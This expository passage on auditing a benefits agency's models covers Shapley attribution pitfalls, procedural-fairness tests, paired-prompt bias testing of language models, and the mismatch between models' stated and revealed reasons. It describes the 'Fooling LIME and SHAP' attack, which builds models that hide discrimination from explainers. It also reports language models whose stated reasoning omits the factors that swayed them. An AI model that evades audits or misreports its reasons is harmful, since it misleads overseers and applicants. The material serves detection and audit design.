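To calculate a Shapley value, a program needs values for the inputs it leaves out. *FairSHAP* (2025) describes taking them from one reference case or from a sample of cases. Another method takes the average score of cases that match on the inputs still included. The choice makes a large difference when inputs are correlated.

Suppose a model ignores postcode and adds 20 points for a South branch, and everyone banks in their own region. Since 40% of claims come from the South, the average addition is 8 points, and a South claim gets 12 points more than average. If the explanation program draws missing values from a sample, the branch gets all 12 points and the postcode gets none. If it averages over matching cases, the postcode and the branch get 6 points each, because either one is enough to predict the extra 20. The second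 result reflects the fact that postcode predicts the score, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether the model uses postcode.

A low attribution does not prove that an input is harmless, because credit can be split among several inputs that carry the same information. Suppose a model adds 12 points if the postcode, branch, phone network or employer's address is in the South. For a claim where all four are, each gets an attribution of 3 points. All four would rank below an account age worth 5 points, although location contributes more than twice as much in total. The agency should therefore add up the attributions of related inputs before ranking them.

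An input can also have no attribution because another input supplies the same information, as the branch does when the agency deletes the postcode. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves that, for a linear model with independent inputs, the Shapley values of a protected trait give an exact test of equal treatment. The guarantee fails when the inputs depend on each other, as they nearly always do in records about people. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which models remained unfair after being altered to shrink the attribution of a protected trait.

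Averages can hide a large effect on a few people. If postcode adds 20 points to the scores of 1% of claims and nothing to the rest, its average attribution is 0.2 points. But the model flags only 5.4% of claims, so postcode could still determine a substantial share of the flags.

Different explanation methods can also disagree about the same decision. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) applied four methods to one prediction that a patient had diabetes. Body mass index counted in favour of the prediction under two methods and against it under SHAP. A tester who tries several methods and reports the most reassuring result therefore learns very little about why the model made its decision.

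### Comparing attributions between groups

Some researchers use attributions to test whether a model treats groups by the same process. Wang and colleagues call a model procedurally fair to two groups if similar people in them get similar decision processes. In symbols,

*d*(Φ(*x*), Φ(*x′*)) ≈ 0 whenever *x* and *x′* are similar and belong to different groups,

where Φ describes how the model reached its decision and *d* measures the difference between two descriptions. In practice, they use attributions for Φ.

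The test picks 50 people at random from each group and matches each with the most similar person in the other group, giving 100 pairs. It then calculates everyone's SHAP attributions and compares those of the two groups. This produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large if group membership had no effect. A model passes if its p-value is above 0.05.

In a paper whose final version appeared in February 2026, Wang and colleagues tried the test on one synthetic dataset and eight real ones, including loans, census records and COMPAS. For each dataset they built one model meant to be fair, using only inputs weakly correlated with the protected trait, and one meant to be unfair. The fair models scored close to 1 on every dataset except German credit, and the unfair ones close to 0.

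This is weaker support than it seems. The researchers used the attributions of the protected trait to confirm that the unfair models were unfair, so they checked the test against the same kind of evidence it uses. A p-value also depends on the number of pairs. A score of 1 means that the test found no difference in 100 pairs, and it might still find one in a larger sample.

One of their results shows that a fair process can produce unequal outcomes. On Dutch census data, the model meant to be fair scored 1.000, but its rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by 14 percentage points.

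The gap in error rates between groups can be a poor guide to the difference in attributions. In *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) measured both in 140 models, which they trained using seven methods five times each on four datasets. The error gap explained only 5.9% of the variation in the attribution measure. On COMPAS data, five training methods had the same average error gap, 0.023, but their attribution differences ranged from 0.034 to 0.193.

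However, the attribution measure in this study has a serious flaw. It is calculated twice for each person, once relative to the average man with the same outcome and once relative to the average woman. Suppose a model gives everyone one point per $1,000 of income. For someone earning $60,000, the attribution to income is 10 points relative to a men's average of $50,000 and 5 points relative to a women's average of $55,000. The attributions differ even though the model treats everyone's income the same way. Popoola and Sheppard warn against this kind of error in their study of matched loan applicants, which uses the same reference point for both people in a pair.

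The scores also seem to depend heavily on the set-up. In a further experiment on the COMPAS data, a model trained without any fairness constraint scored 0.030, compared with 0.193 in the main results. There is therefore better evidence that outcomes and process can differ in fairness than there is about how often they do.

Even similar attributions would not be enough for the benefits agency. The claims model may give a tax mismatch the same number of points in the North and the South, and so pass a test of procedural fairness, while still sending many honest South claimants to an investigator because of the late payroll. The test checks that a reason counts equally for everyone, but the agency's specification also requires it to be a good reason.

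### Models built to give innocent explanations

A supplier can deliberately build a discriminatory model whose explanations look harmless. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how. LIME is another popular program for attributions. Both programs alter a case many times, record how the model responds and work out the attributions from those responses. Many of the altered cases look unlike any real person, so another model can learn to recognise them. The attack combines a discriminatory rule *f* with a harmless rule *ψ*:

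*e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *x* looks like a real case, and *ψ*(*x*) otherwise.

The model then applies the discriminatory rule to real people, while the explanation program mostly tests the harmless one. The researchers built models that decided purely on race or gender and gave them a harmless decoy input to use on the altered cases. The table shows how often the attack moved the top attribution from race or gender to another input. The last column shows how often the version built to fool SHAP made the same decision on real cases as the original discriminatory model.

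| Data | Fooled LIME | Fooled SHAP | Same decision as the original (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 6,172 defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime in 1,994 US communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit, 1,000 applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The version built to fool LIME always made the same decisions as the original model. Fooling SHAP was harder and required making the model discriminate somewhat less.

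Comparing the models' real decisions between groups would have exposed them easily. The original COMPAS model, for example, rated every African-American defendant as high risk and nobody else. This comparison uses no altered cases that a model could detect. A postcode swap is easier to detect, because a claim with a North postcode and a South branch is unusual. A dishonest supplier could design a model to spot such claims and give the same decision as it gave before the swap. The agency can make this harder by changing related fields together and mixing test claims into batches of ordinary ones.

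Later researchers have partly answered the attack. Rawal and colleagues check explanations against real cases with a method called AXE:

1. Take the few inputs that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Find the real cases that are most similar on those inputs alone.
3. See whether the model's decisions on those cases predict its decision on the original case.

If a model decides by race and the explanation names a decoy, people with similar decoy values will often receive different decisions. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025), a fuller account of AXE, describes a test on a replica of the attack by Slack and colleagues. Rawal and colleagues report that AXE detected the manipulation every time.

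AXE is less helpful when the decoy is correlated with the real reason, because it finds inputs that predict the model's decisions, whether or not the model uses them. For example, the claims model might rely on postcode while the explanation names the branch. Claims from the same branch would mostly come from the same area and so get similar decisions, and the false explanation would score well.

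An explanation can also mislead without being false. Suppose a claimant would have avoided a flag with either a North postcode or a smaller tax mismatch. The agency could mention only the mismatch. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) discusses this freedom to choose among valid explanations. It also reports that no method can always eliminate "fairwashing", the use of explanations to make a model look fairer than it is. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes designing audits that withstand advanced manipulation as an open problem.

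A survey by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, calls explanations produced after the fact "structurally incapable" of certifying a fair process. That is reasonable, but finding a fault is easier than certifying fairness, because a single flipped decision can be enough to prove a fault.

### Paired prompts and random variation

Some organisations now use language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, to screen applications or recommend decisions. The equivalent of a field swap for these models is to submit two copies of the same application that differ only in a name, a place or a group, and compare the decisions. The two copies are called a paired prompt.

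A language model's answers vary partly at random, so the tester also needs to repeat identical prompts. If the answers differ in 4% of cases when the prompts are identical and in 7% when the names are different, the name accounts for only the extra 3 percentage points.

For a single application, let *p* be the chance of approval with one name and *q* the chance with the other. Two runs with different names disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two runs with the same name disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) or 2*q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting the average of these last two from the first leaves

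(*p* − *q*)².

The excess is therefore the average squared change in the chance of approval, not the share of people affected. An excess of 3 points could mean that the name reverses the decision every time for 3% of applicants. It could also mean that the name moves 12% of applicants from no chance to an even chance, since 12% × 0.5² is also 3%. Approval rates help distinguish the two. If the name always shifts decisions in the same direction, the overall approval rate changes by 3 points in the first case and 6 in the second.

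With 1,000 applications, the margin of error on the excess is about 2 points, so the excess is unlikely to be due to chance. With 200, the margin is about 4.5 points, so the name might have no effect.

McNemar's test also allows for random variation, because random flips should favour each name about equally often if the name has no effect. It still misses effects that cancel out across cases.

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, recommend controlling the random settings when comparing paired prompts. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of a name, but the agency should also test with the settings it uses in practice, because claimants will face the variation they produce. It should also count refusals to answer as results, because dropping them would hide cases where a model declines to assess applicants from one group more often.

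The wording of a task can change whether a test finds stereotyping. Vladimirova and colleagues asked the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four formats. Stereotyped words appeared in more than 5% of texts for every group when the model continued a story, but no group exceeded 5% when it wrote a personnel memo. The agency should therefore test the exact prompt its staff use, along with several rewordings.

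### Results on hiring, loans and admissions

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used paired prompts to look for influences that models leave out of their stated reasoning. They tested seven models from 2025 on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. Another language model read 30 applications of each type and suggested factors that might affect decisions. It then wrote two versions of each application, one with the suspected factor and one without it or with its opposite.

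The researchers ran McNemar's test on each factor, corrected for the number of factors and discarded any that the model cited as a reason in more than 30% of the flipped decisions. These are some of the largest effects that remained:

| Task | Model | Factor | Change in approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Black applicant | +5.1 points |
| Hiring | Gemma 3 27B | Female applicant | +5.0 points |
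| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Ethnic minority applicant | +6.0 points |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Good English | +4.8 points |
| Admissions | QwQ-32B | Female applicant | +6.0 points |
| Admissions | Gemma 3 12B | White-sounding name | −5.8 points |

All 22 gender effects in the researchers' combined count favoured women, and all 21 effects of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Many of these came from slightly different tests of the same bias, so they are not independent. Under a specification that bars race and gender as reasons, these effects would be faults whichever group benefits.

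The evidence that a factor influences decisions is stronger than the evidence for the direction of its influence, because rewriting an application can change more than the intended factor. A quality check removed 42% of the suggested factors for this reason, and some flawed rewrites probably passed it. The confidence intervals for about a third of the reported effects also include zero. The consistent pattern across tasks and developers is more persuasive than any single figure, although newer models may behave differently.

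There is less evidence about location. In a hiring study, an applicant's distance from the job affected some decisions, but the researchers left this effect out of their main results because distance appeared in the models' explanations. An agency that has barred the use of location would want to know about such an effect even if the model's explanations disclose it.

In a smaller test, GPT-3.5-turbo, by then an old model, showed six significant biases in English, one in Arabic and none in Russian. Finding no bias in one language is therefore weak evidence that a model is unbiased in another. Comparing countries is harder, because the same salary can be high in one country and low in another. The tester could start by comparing two towns in the same country, then adjust incomes and prices before comparing countries.

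### Stated reasons and revealed reasons

In one example from the study by Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about religion. In its reasoning, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the rejection and as outweighed by good credit in the approval. It did not give religion as a reason in either case.

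Random variation could explain a single pair like this, but over all 2,500 applications the model approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, which would be very unlikely by chance. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped.

Models differ in how much they disclose. GPT-4.1 cited one race-related factor in 6% of its ordinary responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast cited it in 67.5%. Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant. The background could still have affected the decision, so the tester still has to change the background and compare the decisions.

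To check their method, the researchers instructed a model to be biased and to either hide or state the bias. The method detected 85% of the hidden biases and correctly excluded all the stated ones. It can find only factors that a person or program has proposed testing.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) directly measured how well language models' stated reasons match their choices. They asked four models, each with and without extended reasoning, to choose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, and the model also had to name the attribute that mattered most.

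For each model and topic, the researchers used 400 problems to estimate how much weight the model gave to each attribute, then tested the estimates on 100 new problems. If *d* is the difference between the two options on an attribute and *β* is its estimated weight, then

log[P(A) / P(B)] = *β*₀ + *β*₁*d*₁ + *β*₂*d*₂ + *β*₃*d*₃ + *β*₄*d*₄.

The revealed reason is the attribute whose *βd* most supports the predicted choice. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety 1.0, and drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety. Efficacy contributes 1.5 and safety 2.0, so safety is the revealed reason for choosing A, even though efficacy has the larger weight.

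The estimates predicted 80.4% of the new choices, but the attribute a model named matched the revealed reason only 61.0% of the time. Separately asking the same model to score the importance of each attribute gave a similar match rate of 61.3%. The match rate ranged from 36.8% on software choices for GPT-5-nano without extended reasoning to 85.2% on policy choices for GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning.

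Some mismatches are unimportant because two attributes mattered almost equally. The stated and revealed reasons differed in 42.0% of cases when the top two attributes were closest in importance, and in 11.0% when those attributes were furthest apart. The models also did not name attributes at random. When the researchers replaced one attribute of the drugs with an irrelevant one, such as the symmetry of the packaging, models named it in at most 0.3% of cases.

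The most useful evidence comes from 314 cases where the stated and revealed reasons differed. Removing the revealed reason from the prompt changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, while removing the stated one changed it in 36.0%. Some choices would have changed anyway, since two answers to the same problem disagreed about 27% of the time in the wider experiment when the researchers repeated it or reordered its parts. But this random variation affects both figures, so the gap between them suggests that the revealed reason was usually the better guide.

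Freedman and Toni's results come from simple, invented choices, and their estimates are approximations that got a fifth of the choices wrong. Real applications contain much more information, some of it in free text. The method is still practical for an agency whose language model recommends investigations. The agency could write several hundred invented claims that vary in a few facts, estimate the weight the model gives each fact, and compare these weights with the reasons the model gives investigators.

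### Testing an explanation before relying on it

Explanations are most useful for suggesting what to test. If a model has hundreds of inputs, the agency cannot try every change, but it can use attributions to choose which inputs and combinations to examine more closely. A language model's stated reasons may also include a factor that nobody had thought to include in a paired prompt.

The agency can then test the explanations. Suppose that, according to the attributions, the tax mismatch is the main reason for 300 of the claims model's 540 flags. The agency removes the mismatch from each of those 300 claims and scores them again. If 240 flags disappear, the mismatch was necessary for those 240 decisions.

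The other 60 claims may have had more than one sufficient reason. To find out, the agency restores the mismatch and sets the other inputs to ordinary values. If 40 of the 60 are still flagged, the mismatch was enough on its own to flag those 40. For the remaining 20, the mismatch was neither necessary nor sufficient, so the agency should not give it to the claimants as the reason.

An accurate explanation helps an honest claimant respond to a flag. If they learn that a mismatch caused it, they can show that their employer filed its payroll late. But they cannot know that the same thing is happening to hundreds of other people in the South. The agency can discover that only by comparing the regions.
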